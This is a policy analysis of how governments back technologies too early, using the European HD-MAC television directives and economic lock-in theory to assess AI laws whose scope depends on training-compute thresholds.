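# When governments back a technology too early, and what that teaches about AI laws tied to compute or model design

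## How governments commit to a technology, and how AI laws describe theirs

In May 1992 European ministers adopted *Council Directive 92/38/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992), which required broadcasters to use HD-MAC, a largely analog standard, for any high-definition television that was not fully digital. Digital systems then overtook HD-MAC, and the European Commission changed course in 1993 (van Loon, 1996, *Directive on the use of standards for the transmission of television signals*).

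Other governments have had similar experiences. France built Minitel, a national network of home terminals, about a decade before the web, and Japan spent the 1980s funding a "Fifth Generation" of computers for artificial intelligence along lines that the industry did not follow. Today, the European Union, California and New York decide which AI models carry extra duties largely by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states, as Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining frontier model*. People worry that if developers find other ways to make models powerful, these thresholds could apply to the wrong models.

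### Four forms of commitment

State backing here means a government's commitment to one technical approach. It comes in four forms, which go wrong in different ways.

A government can fund research, as Japan did. If the research fails, the money is lost, but nobody outside the laboratories has to change what they do, and the commitment ends when the funding does. A government can also build and run a service, as France's telephone administration did with Minitel. By the time something better appears, households have terminals and businesses depend on the network, so closing it hurts the people who use it.

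A government can also require a standard. The European Community's 1992 directive required every new widescreen television sold there from January 1994 to contain a decoder for D2-MAC, a standard related to HD-MAC. If the required standard turns out to be a mistake, manufacturers, broadcasters and buyers pay for it, and the government may pay very little.

Finally, a government can write a technology or a number into a scope rule, the part of a law that says which products, models or companies its duties apply to. A scope rule of this kind does not push anyone toward the technology it names. No company has to train a model with 10^26 operations because California's legislature chose that figure. A bad scope rule puts duties in the wrong place. It can be over-inclusive, covering cases the legislature did not want to reach, or under-inclusive, missing cases it did. An outdated AI threshold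 would therefore require paperwork for harmless models or miss dangerous ones, but it would not leave companies with unsold products, as a failed standard like HD-MAC can.

Governments sometimes combine these forms. The 1992 directive made HD-MAC a required standard, but a scope rule limited the requirement to transmissions that were "not completely digital". One of the directive's obligations was to start only after ministers had agreed on subsidies.

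### Lock-in, obsolescence and acting too early

Obsolescence happens when something newer replaces what a technology or rule was built around, so the technology loses its usefulness or the rule no longer fits. Lock-in happens when a technology or rule is so difficult or expensive to leave that it persists after a better alternative exists.

An ordinary flat can contain both a locked-in technology and an obsolete one. The wall sockets are locked in because, even if somebody designed a safer and smaller plug, the owner would not rewire the rooms and replace every appliance to use it. The sockets are not obsolete, since they deliver current as well as they ever did. The DVD player in the cupboard is obsolete but was never locked in, because the owner was able to switch to streaming in an evening.

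Similarly, a law does the most damage when it no longer fits and nobody can easily change it. An outdated threshold does limited damage if a regulator can change it within months, and a threshold that nobody can change does no damage while it still covers the right models.

Losing bets look foolish in hindsight, so a commitment should be called premature only on the basis of what the people who made it knew, or could have found out, at the time. The outcome alone proves little, since a government may lose with the best candidate available or win with a poor one. The relevant evidence is what engineers had demonstrated before the decision, who had warned against it, and what harm another two years of waiting would have done. For HD-MAC, some of that evidence is in the directive's preamble, which mentions "a trend towards digital television broadcasting emissions" and provides for review in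 view of "foreseeable technical progress". The ministers therefore knew that a rival existed, but the preamble doesn't show whether they had reason to think it was close.

Waiting can also be a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. One response is to commit to less. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), favors starting with transparency duties, as California, New York and Illinois have done, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". That seems sensible, but lawmakers would still have to draft a scope rule, because even a transparency law must define who has to comply.

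### How developers train a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter or weight. To train a language model, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each next token. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

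A second stage, post-training, adapts the result. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

Most leading models share one network design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The language networks that dominated before it worked through a sentence in order, carrying a running summary forward, so the computer could not start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. During training, a transformer handles all the positions at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.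 In a text-generating model it compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "Anna dropped the glass because she tripped", a trained network can put a heavy weight on "Anna" when it processes "she".

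Doing the work in parallel made training much faster, which made far larger training runs practical. The larger of the 2017 models, a translation system, trained for three and a half days on eight chips and used about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The EU's threshold is roughly 430,000 times higher.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about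 a thousand such chips a year. Real chips fall well short of full speed, and the worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use half of full speed.

For a transformer there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six operations per parameter for each token.

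Training a model with a hundred billion parameters (10^11) on ten trillion tokens (10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60 percent of the EU's threshold and 6 percent of the one in California and New York. Doubling the parameters while keeping the data the same raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but still far below the states' threshold.

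The formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of its training data, so compute is a poor guide to size. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The shortcut also assumes a "dense" transformer, which uses every parameter on every token. Some newer designs activate only part of the network for each token, so the full parameter count overstates their arithmetic. The shortcut omits the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because the width of their models (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token) was much greater than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input.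 The European Commission's guidelines repeat the one-twelfth condition but apply it to the total number of parameters, a test that practically any language model passes. This looks like a slip, and it has little practical effect because providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. But it is a small example of how adopting a formula can bring assumptions about model design into an official text.

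### Why lawmakers use it as a proxy

Legislators care about whether a model could do serious harm, but nobody can measure that directly. So they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

The case for compute rests on a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues found in language models. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, fell smoothly as compute grew, provided that the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. Even a drop of this size can matter, because lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks.

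Compute is also a practical measure. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and a high threshold automatically spares small firms because they cannot afford to reach it. They also think the measure is hard to evade, since cutting compute generally makes a model weaker.

Nobody in this debate treats compute as a good measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter for choosing which models get a closer look, and that tests of the models themselves should determine what safeguards they need. This is a fairly strong answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but a weaker answer to the complaint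 that it is getting cruder, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never get the closer look.

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold lets more capable models through each year. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen gradually. In 2024 they also advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute used. That advice is now outdated. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) used pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. European and Californian law count later training stages toward the total, but a count of training operations cannot include the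 computing done each time somebody uses the finished model.

A fixed threshold could also become too broad, because training runs have been growing. The research group Epoch AI warns that such a threshold will cover a large number of models unless legislators raise it. A single number could thus cover models it should leave out while missing others it should include, which makes it hard to tell whether to raise or lower it.

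### The question and the evidence

The question is whether AI laws that rest on training compute, or on descriptions of today's models, run the risk that caught HD-MAC, and which drafting features have helped other rules to avoid it. The famous failures cannot settle this alone, because they mostly concern money, networks and compulsory standards, and a compute threshold is a scope rule. Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

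- Economic and legal theory can explain why early choices stick and when waiting pays, though not how often either happens.
- Histories of HD-MAC, the Fifth Generation project and Minitel can establish what officials knew when they decided, without which "premature" is only hindsight.
- Comparison with early commitments that worked is a check on the habit of remembering only the failures.
- Older statutes that named a device or a figure are the closest relatives of a compute threshold, and some have had decades in which to age.
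- The wording of current AI laws determines how much actually hangs on the number and what else could bring a model into scope.
- Measurements of AI models can test whether compute still picks out the most capable ones.
- The record of update mechanisms can show whether officials change an outdated figure when the law allows them to.

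## Economic and legal theory: why early choices stick and when waiting pays

Some technologies improve as more people use them. A telephone is worth more when there are more people to call, and engineers make aircraft safer by studying the ones already flying. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The economist W. Brian Arthur used this idea to show how a market could settle on a worse technology even if every buyer chose sensibly. He circulated the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

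### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must pick A or B on the spot and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, have some reason to prefer A. The other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and what each person gets from a technology depends on her own taste plus the number of people who have already chosen it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

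| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + users of A | 7.5 + users of B |
| S-type | 7.5 + users of A | 10 + users of B |

At first people follow their own tastes. Suppose they arrive in the order S, R, R, S, R, R, R, so that A has five users and B has two. The eighth person is an S-type, who would have picked B if she had come first. But B is now worth 10 + 2 = 12 to her and A is worth 7.5 + 5 = 12.5, so she picks A. Her choice makes A even more attractive to the next S-type, and from then on everybody picks A.

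Lock-in begins when one technology leads by three adopters, because a lead that size outweighs a preference worth 2.5. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead one step toward one or the other, and it takes nine arrivals on average for either technology to get three ahead. The winner depends only on the order of arrival. Among ten people, five of each type, all ten adopt A if three R-types happen to come first, and all ten adopt B if three S-types do.

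With the same numbers, a small early subsidy can decide which technology wins. To lock in B, a government would have to pay the first person at most slightly more than 2.5, the second 1.5 and the third 0.5, after which people would keep choosing B without payment. Once A leads by 100, the government would have to pay an S-type more than 97.5 to choose B, or an R-type more than 102.5, and the next person nearly as much. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favorite should tilt the process toward it at the outset. That is good advice only if the favorite is the better technology, and the government has the least evidence about that at the outset.

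The result depends on returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. When returns diminish like this, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, so the two technologies share the market. They may also share it if both eventually stop improving. Arthur also assumed that adopters can't wait and don't think about later adopters, and that nobody owns A or B. He left open whether real markets behave this way.

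### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), describes a real case. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters on his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often, and Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Some rival designs had no typebars, so they didn't need Sholes's QWERTY layout. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

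David argued that the keyboard layout persisted because typists' skills had to match their machines. Offices bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it, and the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. Retraining a typist was expensive, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David thought this had left the world with "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a layout by August Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

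In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article for general readers in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy report, which they had found after a long search. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 percent faster, and eighteen who practiced on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the report calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which hid almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and, according to a professor who later tested it, had run the Navy experiment himself.

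That professor, Earle Strong, ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who received the same extra training. The groups were small, but the other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe also found differences of only a few percent.

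QWERTY may even have been an excellent choice for its time. On the early machines, neighboring typebars tended to jam, so a good layout separated letters that often occur together. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) count how often neighboring typebars would strike in succession when typing a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words. They find 146 cases with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak.

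Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the way people used the theory. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three things that "the past matters" can mean. An early choice can have a lasting but harmless effect, as when somebody parts their hair on the left for life because they once happened to. A choice can turn out badly although nobody could have known better. Or people can end up with an inferior option when they knew of a better one and had a workable way to get it. Only in this third case could anybody have remedied the mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it arises only under very restrictive conditions. The third case is close to the test for calling a government's commitment premature.

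In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and would be better for a large population. Adopters who look only at their own payoffs lock in A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if somebody owned B, the owner would pay early adopters to choose it and earn the money back from later ones. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win.

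The critics' real example of a lead that didn't last is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. VHS then arrived with twice the recording time and outsold Betamax within months. Laboratory evidence also favors the critics. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, recounts that in 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested experimental markets for lock-in and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. However, people in a laboratory don't give up years of training when they switch products.

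Arthur's mechanism still holds under its own assumptions, but QWERTY is poor evidence that markets often get stuck with bad technology. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Peter Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges that suggests a middle position. The railway builders could not foresee everything, but they understood that early track would lead others to build more of the same width, and they tried to lock in their own standard.

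The critics' argument is much less reassuring about governments, because their remedy depends on an owner who profits from the switch, and nobody owns a broadcasting directive or a legal definition. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked in to inferior technologies, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known."

### Would a central authority choose better?

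A government might hope to avoid the market's mistakes by making the choice itself. Robin Cowan studied this in his thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, and in a 1991 article on technologies of unknown merit. In his model, a central authority picks one technology in each period. Each use improves that technology and reveals something about how good it is.

The authority should sometimes try the option that looks worse. Suppose technology A is worth 5 each time it is used, and technology B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1. B's average is 4.5, so a buyer who thinks only of herself picks A. If everyone does the same, nobody learns which value B has. An authority responsible for 20 purchases would try B once. It expects to lose 0.5 on that trial, but it has an even chance of gaining 3 on each of the other 19 purchases, which is worth 28.5 on average.

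Real trials are noisier than this, so a good technology may do badly in its first test by chance. The authority then sensibly goes back to A, which improves with every use until testing B again is no longer worthwhile, even if B was better all along. Cowan found that the authority does better than an uncontrolled market on average but cannot guarantee that the better technology wins. His simulations also suggested that stronger learning effects lead to earlier lock-in and a higher chance of locking in the inferior technology. He gave light-water nuclear reactors as a real example.

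Authorities should therefore spread their early trials and value them partly for the information they produce. Acemoglu (2011) argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* that markets may invest too little in technologies that will become useful only later, which is a related reason to support alternatives. The theory doesn't support putting all the money on the early favorite, but it also doesn't imply that a government chose badly just because the technology it backed lost.

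### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

The same trade-off between learning and commitment appears in regulation. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to control while few people depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse cheaply.

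A two-period example shows when a government should wait. Suppose it is considering a safety standard built around today's technology. Setting up the standard would cost €10 million and prevent the coming year's harm. There is an even chance that the technology changes by the end of the year, in which case the government must spend €6 million to undo the standard and another €10 million to set up a new one. Acting now therefore costs €10 million if the technology lasts and €26 million if it changes, or €18 million on average.

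If the government waits a year, it knows which standard to adopt and pays 10 once, but the public suffers a year of harm. If the harm comes to 3, waiting costs 13 in total and is the better choice. If the harm comes to 12, waiting costs 22 and is the worse one. The two options break even when the harm is 8. In general, waiting pays when

harm suffered meanwhile < chance of change × (cost of undoing + cost of replacing)

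The right-hand side is small when a rule is easy to change. If updating the standard cost only 1 in total, acting now would cost 10.5 on average, and waiting would be better only if the year's harm were below 0.5. Adopting a rule early can therefore make sense even when it will probably become outdated, provided officials can revise it cheaply.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year settles the question and that a standard costs the same to introduce later. If the year teaches the government nothing, it has suffered a harm of 3 and still faces the original gamble, for a total of 21. Collingridge's worry was that the cost of introducing a standard would rise. If companies become so dependent on unregulated products that it rises from 10 to 16, waiting costs 19 and acting now is slightly better. The people harmed during the wait are also often not the people who would pay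 for a mistaken standard, so adding up the two costs hides a political choice.

### How specific should a law be?

Lawmakers can try to make a rule less likely to need changing by writing it to be technology-neutral. Such a rule describes a function, result or harm, whereas a technology-specific rule names a technique or device. For example, a technology-neutral law on electronic signatures could accept any method that reliably identifies the signer, while a technology-specific one could name a single cryptographic method.

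The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops showed in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that people use the word "neutrality" for different goals. They may want the law to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid favoring one technology over its rivals, or to last for a long time. These goals can conflict with legal certainty, because a rule abstract enough to cover future inventions may be too vague for a company to know what it requires today.

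Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), distinguished laws that ignore technology altogether from laws that regulate a particular technology without favoring any way of implementing it. He also described laws that allow alternatives on paper but really fit only one existing technology. This last kind is relevant to compute thresholds. A rule that counts arithmetic operations looks neutral because it applies to transformers and any other network design, but it rests on an assumption about technology and works only if dangerous ability continues to come mainly from large amounts of training.

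In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), Lyria Bennett Moses questioned whether laws should target technology at all. She argued that a new technology usually matters to the law because it lets people do new things or makes old rules fit badly, and that lawmakers should start from those problems. If people can cause the same harm with an old tool, a law limited to the new tool needs further justification. This approach is useful, but lawmakers still have to decide whom a law covers. For example, a legislature worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks may want developers to take precautions before any attack occurs, and it would have to specify which developers must do so.

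Paul Ohm made the opposite case in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). Under a neutral surveillance law, police powers extend automatically to new tools that legislators never considered. A law that names today's tools applies to less and less as those tools disappear, which forces the legislature to think again. Ohm therefore argues that obsolescence can be useful, because it acts as an informal expiry date. However, this works only if legislators do return to the subject and the gap in the law does little harm in the meantime. An AI law that gradually stops covering dangerous models might meet neither condition.

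Engineers and regulators draw a related distinction between design standards and performance standards. A design standard for a fire door might require solid wood of a certain thickness, while a performance standard would require the door to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. An inspector can check the thickness with a ruler, but the design standard excludes a thinner door made of a new material that resists fire better. The performance standard allows the new door, but it requires a reliable test, and manufacturers may build doors that pass the test and fail in a real building fire.

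HD-MAC was a design standard because the directive told broadcasters which transmission system to use. A compute threshold doesn't tell developers how to build a model or how it must perform, so strictly it is neither a design standard nor a performance standard. But it is closer to a design standard, because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. A performance-based scope rule would cover models that show certain dangerous abilities in tests. Such a rule might stay relevant for longer, but developers couldn't know whether it applied until the model had been built and tested, whereas they can know in advance whether a compute threshold applies.

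### Three ways a scope rule can go wrong

Lock-in theory mostly concerns decisions that make people adopt a technology, such as a subsidy for B. A compute threshold doesn't promote any technology, so if the analogy with failed technology bets holds, it must hold for other reasons, and the theories above suggest three.

The simplest is misfit, where the technology changes but the rule doesn't, so the rule becomes over-inclusive or under-inclusive. This can happen even if nobody reacts to the law. It is the "chance of change" in the waiting example. The damage depends on how long the misfit lasts.

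Steering is different because the law itself changes what developers do. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and stay below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Under the relationship Kaplan and colleagues found between compute and prediction error, that 10 percent cut would raise the model's error by only about half a percent. Cutting a run from 10^27 to below the threshold would raise it by more than 12 percent. Avoiding the threshold therefore increases error only slightly for runs planned just above it and much more for runs planned far above it, at least while developers have no good substitute for training compute. If they have one that the law doesn't count, such as extra computing when somebody uses the model, the threshold gives them a reason to invest in it, so a scope rule can act a little like a subsidy for whatever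 it leaves out.

The remaining danger is entrenchment, where legislatures copy a number and interested parties defend it until it becomes hard to change. Arthur's model fits this surprisingly well if the adopters are legislatures. Once one state has chosen a figure, companies have systems for calculating it and lawyers know how to interpret it, so the next state finds it easier to choose the same one. California and New York already use the same figure. David's point about compatibility applies too, because a state that chooses a different figure gives companies a second threshold to track. Companies just below the threshold would also lobby against lowering it. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is missing, because nobody owns a better threshold and so nobody can profit as its owner by persuading legislatures to switch.

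Entrenchment becomes serious when the figure is wrong and many laws contain it. A legislature can reduce that risk by letting officials update the figure, but this helps only if they do so.

Theory cannot establish how likely any of this is. Applying the waiting rule requires knowing the odds that a technology will change and the cost of undoing a commitment, and neither can be derived from a model. Arthur's result cannot show whether legislatures copy one another enough to lock in a numerical threshold, and Cowan's cannot show whether a particular government made a reasonable bet that failed or ignored evidence it already had.

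## The European HD-MAC television standard

HD-MAC, an analog standard that digital television overtook, was the last stage of a legal plan that had been going wrong for years. The European Community tried in 1986 and again in 1992 to make satellite broadcasters use a family of standards called MAC, but most kept using PAL, a color system from the 1960s.

### How MAC and HD-MAC worked

A color television signal carries both brightness and color. PAL, SECAM (the French system) and NTSC (the American one) send the two together, placing the color information in gaps in the brightness signal. Receivers can't separate them perfectly, so with PAL or NTSC a finely striped shirt may shimmer with false colors.

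MAC, short for Multiplexed Analogue Components, avoided this by sending color and brightness one after the other. Each line of a European television picture takes 64 microseconds (millionths of a second) to transmit, and the picture itself fills about 52 of them. A MAC transmitter stored the line, then squeezed the color information into about 17 microseconds and the brightness into about 35. That left about 12 microseconds, mostly for digital sound and data. The receiver stretched both parts back to full length and displayed them together.

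The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the detailed specifications for MAC in March 1985, according to Mertens and Wood (1986). Wood later recalled the hope that MAC would end the division between PAL and SECAM countries, which had cost consumers a lot of money.

An ordinary MAC picture had 625 lines, like PAL. HD-MAC doubled that to 1,250 and widened the picture from 4:3 proportions to 16:9. High-definition pictures need roughly five times the bandwidth of ordinary ones, far more than a satellite channel could carry, so the HD-MAC encoder left out detail that viewers were unlikely to miss. It divided the picture into small blocks and measured how much each was moving. It sent still blocks in full detail, spread over several scans of the screen. It sent fast-moving blocks at once but in less detail, because people see less detail in moving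 things. The encoder also sent digital assistance data, which recorded its choice for each block so that the receiver could rebuild the image. Equipment at both ends processed the picture digitally, but the picture itself traveled as an analog signal.

A household with equipment for D2-MAC, the ordinary-definition version that France and Germany had chosen, could watch an HD-MAC broadcast in ordinary definition. Broadcasters could therefore introduce D2-MAC first and HD-MAC later without making D2-MAC sets useless, much as color television had not made black-and-white sets useless.

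### The 1986 directive and the satellites it missed

European governments acted in 1986 mainly because of Japan. The Japanese public broadcaster NHK had worked on high-definition television since the 1960s. In May 1986, at an international standards meeting in Dubrovnik, Japan asked other countries to adopt its system, with support from the United States. The Europeans refused. *The Historical Development of HDTV*, a June 1990 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that they objected because the system was incompatible with European equipment, it threatened European manufacturers, and its supporters were rushing the decision. Kleinsteuber (1995), in *New Media Technologies in Europe*, adds that the patents on PAL and SECAM, which had helped limit Japanese companies to 14 percent of the European market for television sets, were going to expire.

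That November, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 86/529/EEC* (1986) required direct satellite broadcasting to use only MAC systems. Its preamble called it "indispensable" to give manufacturers and operators a guarantee for their investments. But the directive defined direct satellite broadcasting as broadcasting on channels between 11.7 and 12.5 gigahertz that a 1977 conference in Geneva had assigned to individual countries.

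Governments had planned those channels for high-power satellites, which would each carry a few programs to one country. Other satellites used different frequencies and lower power, and were officially meant for telecommunications and supplying cable networks. By the late 1980s households could receive these satellites directly with a somewhat larger dish, but the directive did not apply to them.

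SES, a private company in Luxembourg, launched such a satellite, Astra 1A, in December 1988. Its customers could broadcast in PAL, so most viewers could use their existing televisions without a MAC decoder. Hart (1999), in *Digital Television in Europe and Japan*, reports that SES quickly leased out all sixteen channels. Meanwhile, Germany's first high-power satellite failed soon after launch because its solar panels did not unfold, and several channels on the French satellites didn't work.

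MAC hurt companies that used it. British Satellite Broadcasting had to use a version called D-MAC, and its decoder chips from Germany arrived late. Tekkiepix's *MAC* describes the company waiting for them while its rival, Rupert Murdoch's Sky, broadcast in PAL through Astra to cheap receivers that already worked. Sequentia (1994), the newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, counted 202 satellite television services in western Europe in June 1994. Of these, 140 used PAL, 27 used SECAM and only 35 used any form of MAC.

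The Council of the European Communities wanted one standard for satellite television in the home, but its directive used a frequency band as a proxy for satellites that broadcast to homes. That proxy was accurate only while homes could not receive satellites in other bands. Once they could, the directive missed some of the broadcasts it was meant to cover and put the companies it covered at a disadvantage against those it missed. The Council admitted in the preamble to its 1992 directive that the earlier one had created a "dual regime" and, as a result, a "dual market".

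### The 1992 directive and the British veto

The first directive expired at the end of 1991, so the European Commission had to propose a replacement. According to *Standards for satellite broadcasting of TV signals*, a notice from CORDIS, the Community's research information service, the July 1991 proposal required HD-MAC for any high-definition transmission and D2-MAC for all new satellite services, whatever their frequency. It would have applied until December 2001.

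Closing the gap in this way meant regulating broadcasters who had already built businesses on PAL. The British government objected that too few people owned D2-MAC receivers for new services to compete with existing ones. In a written answer to Parliament in October 1991, the minister John Redwood called the plan "anti-competitive" (Hansard, 1991). Commercial broadcasters were also hostile. Werner Klatten, the president of their association, later described the Commission's approach as "harmonization by regulation" and thanked God that it had failed.

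The proposal became weaker with each draft. By December 1991, it required HD-MAC only for high-definition transmissions that were not fully digital, and its end date had moved to 1999, according to CORDIS. The final text of May 1992 was to expire in 1998. It required D2-MAC only for widescreen services and for new services starting after January 1, 1995. The new services could also broadcast the same programs in PAL or SECAM. Manufacturers had to put a decoder socket on nearly every new television that lacked a D2-MAC decoder, and new cable networks had to be able to carry HD-MAC.

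The most important concession was that the duty on new services would take effect only three months after the Council agreed on financial support for them. The Commission planned to spend 850 million ecu (the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced one for one) over five years on widescreen programs and D2-MAC transmission. Britain, which had few television manufacturers and was home to most of Europe's international commercial broadcasters, vetoed the subsidy in 1992. The veto therefore blocked the legal duty as well as the money, and in January 1993 Philips stopped making HD-MAC sets.

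Consumers had shown little interest anyway. Thomson's first D2-MAC sets cost about 10,000 German marks in 1991, and Kleinsteuber reports that manufacturers sold only a few thousand widescreen sets in Germany during the first two years.

### The retreat and the move to digital broadcasting

In July 1993 the Council agreed to spend 228 million ecu on widescreen television, whatever standard broadcasters used. It also asked the Commission to revise the 1992 directive into a "flexible and workable" framework, according to CORDIS's *Council adopts a framework agreement for an action plan*. The replacement took until October 1995. Van Loon records that it repealed the old directive when it entered into force that November, so the abandoned policy had remained law for more than two years.

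Even then, lawmakers found it hard to remove the old standard completely. The Commission's draft of November 1993 let ordinary-definition widescreen broadcasters use D2-MAC, systems compatible with PAL and SECAM, or digital systems, but it still required HD-MAC for any high-definition service that was not fully digital. The European Parliament's *Use of standards for the transmission of television signals* (1994) describes the same requirement in the text Parliament approved in April 1994. By then the requirement was obsolete but did little harm, because European broadcasters had lost interest in analog high definition.

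A different group developed the digital standards. A few European companies and officials had begun meeting informally in 1991, led by the German telecommunications ministry. In September 1993, broadcasters, manufacturers, satellite operators and public agencies signed an agreement creating the Digital Video Broadcasting group (DVB). It adopted MPEG-2, an international method for compressing digital video, and asked broadcasters what they needed before choosing the technology. Broadcasters cared much more about adding channels than about sharper pictures, so DVB's systems supported high definition but did not require it. By the summer of 1997, companies had launched digital services in France, the Benelux countries and Scandinavia.

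### Who spent what

Published estimates of HD-MAC's cost differ by a factor of eight. Homer (1993), in *Europe's television set blows a pounds 2bn fuse*, quotes the European Policy Forum, a cross-party group, which put the cost to "the EC taxpayer" at more than 625 million ecu. European Voice (1996) refers to research spending of 5 billion ecu.

The lower figure, 625 million ecu, is probably not all public money. Kleinsteuber gives it as the entire capital of Eureka 95, the research project that developed HD-MAC, and companies paid for much of that project. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter, the first phase, which ended in 1989, cost about $318 million, and 60 percent of that was private money. If companies paid the same share of the 625 million ecu, governments paid about 250 million.

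The public share may have risen later. France gave Thomson, Philips and other participants 80.5 million ecu between July 1990 and the end of 1992, covering half of the costs concerned, according to CORDIS's *Authorization for State aid, France*. Much of the public money came from national governments because Eureka was outside the Community's authority.

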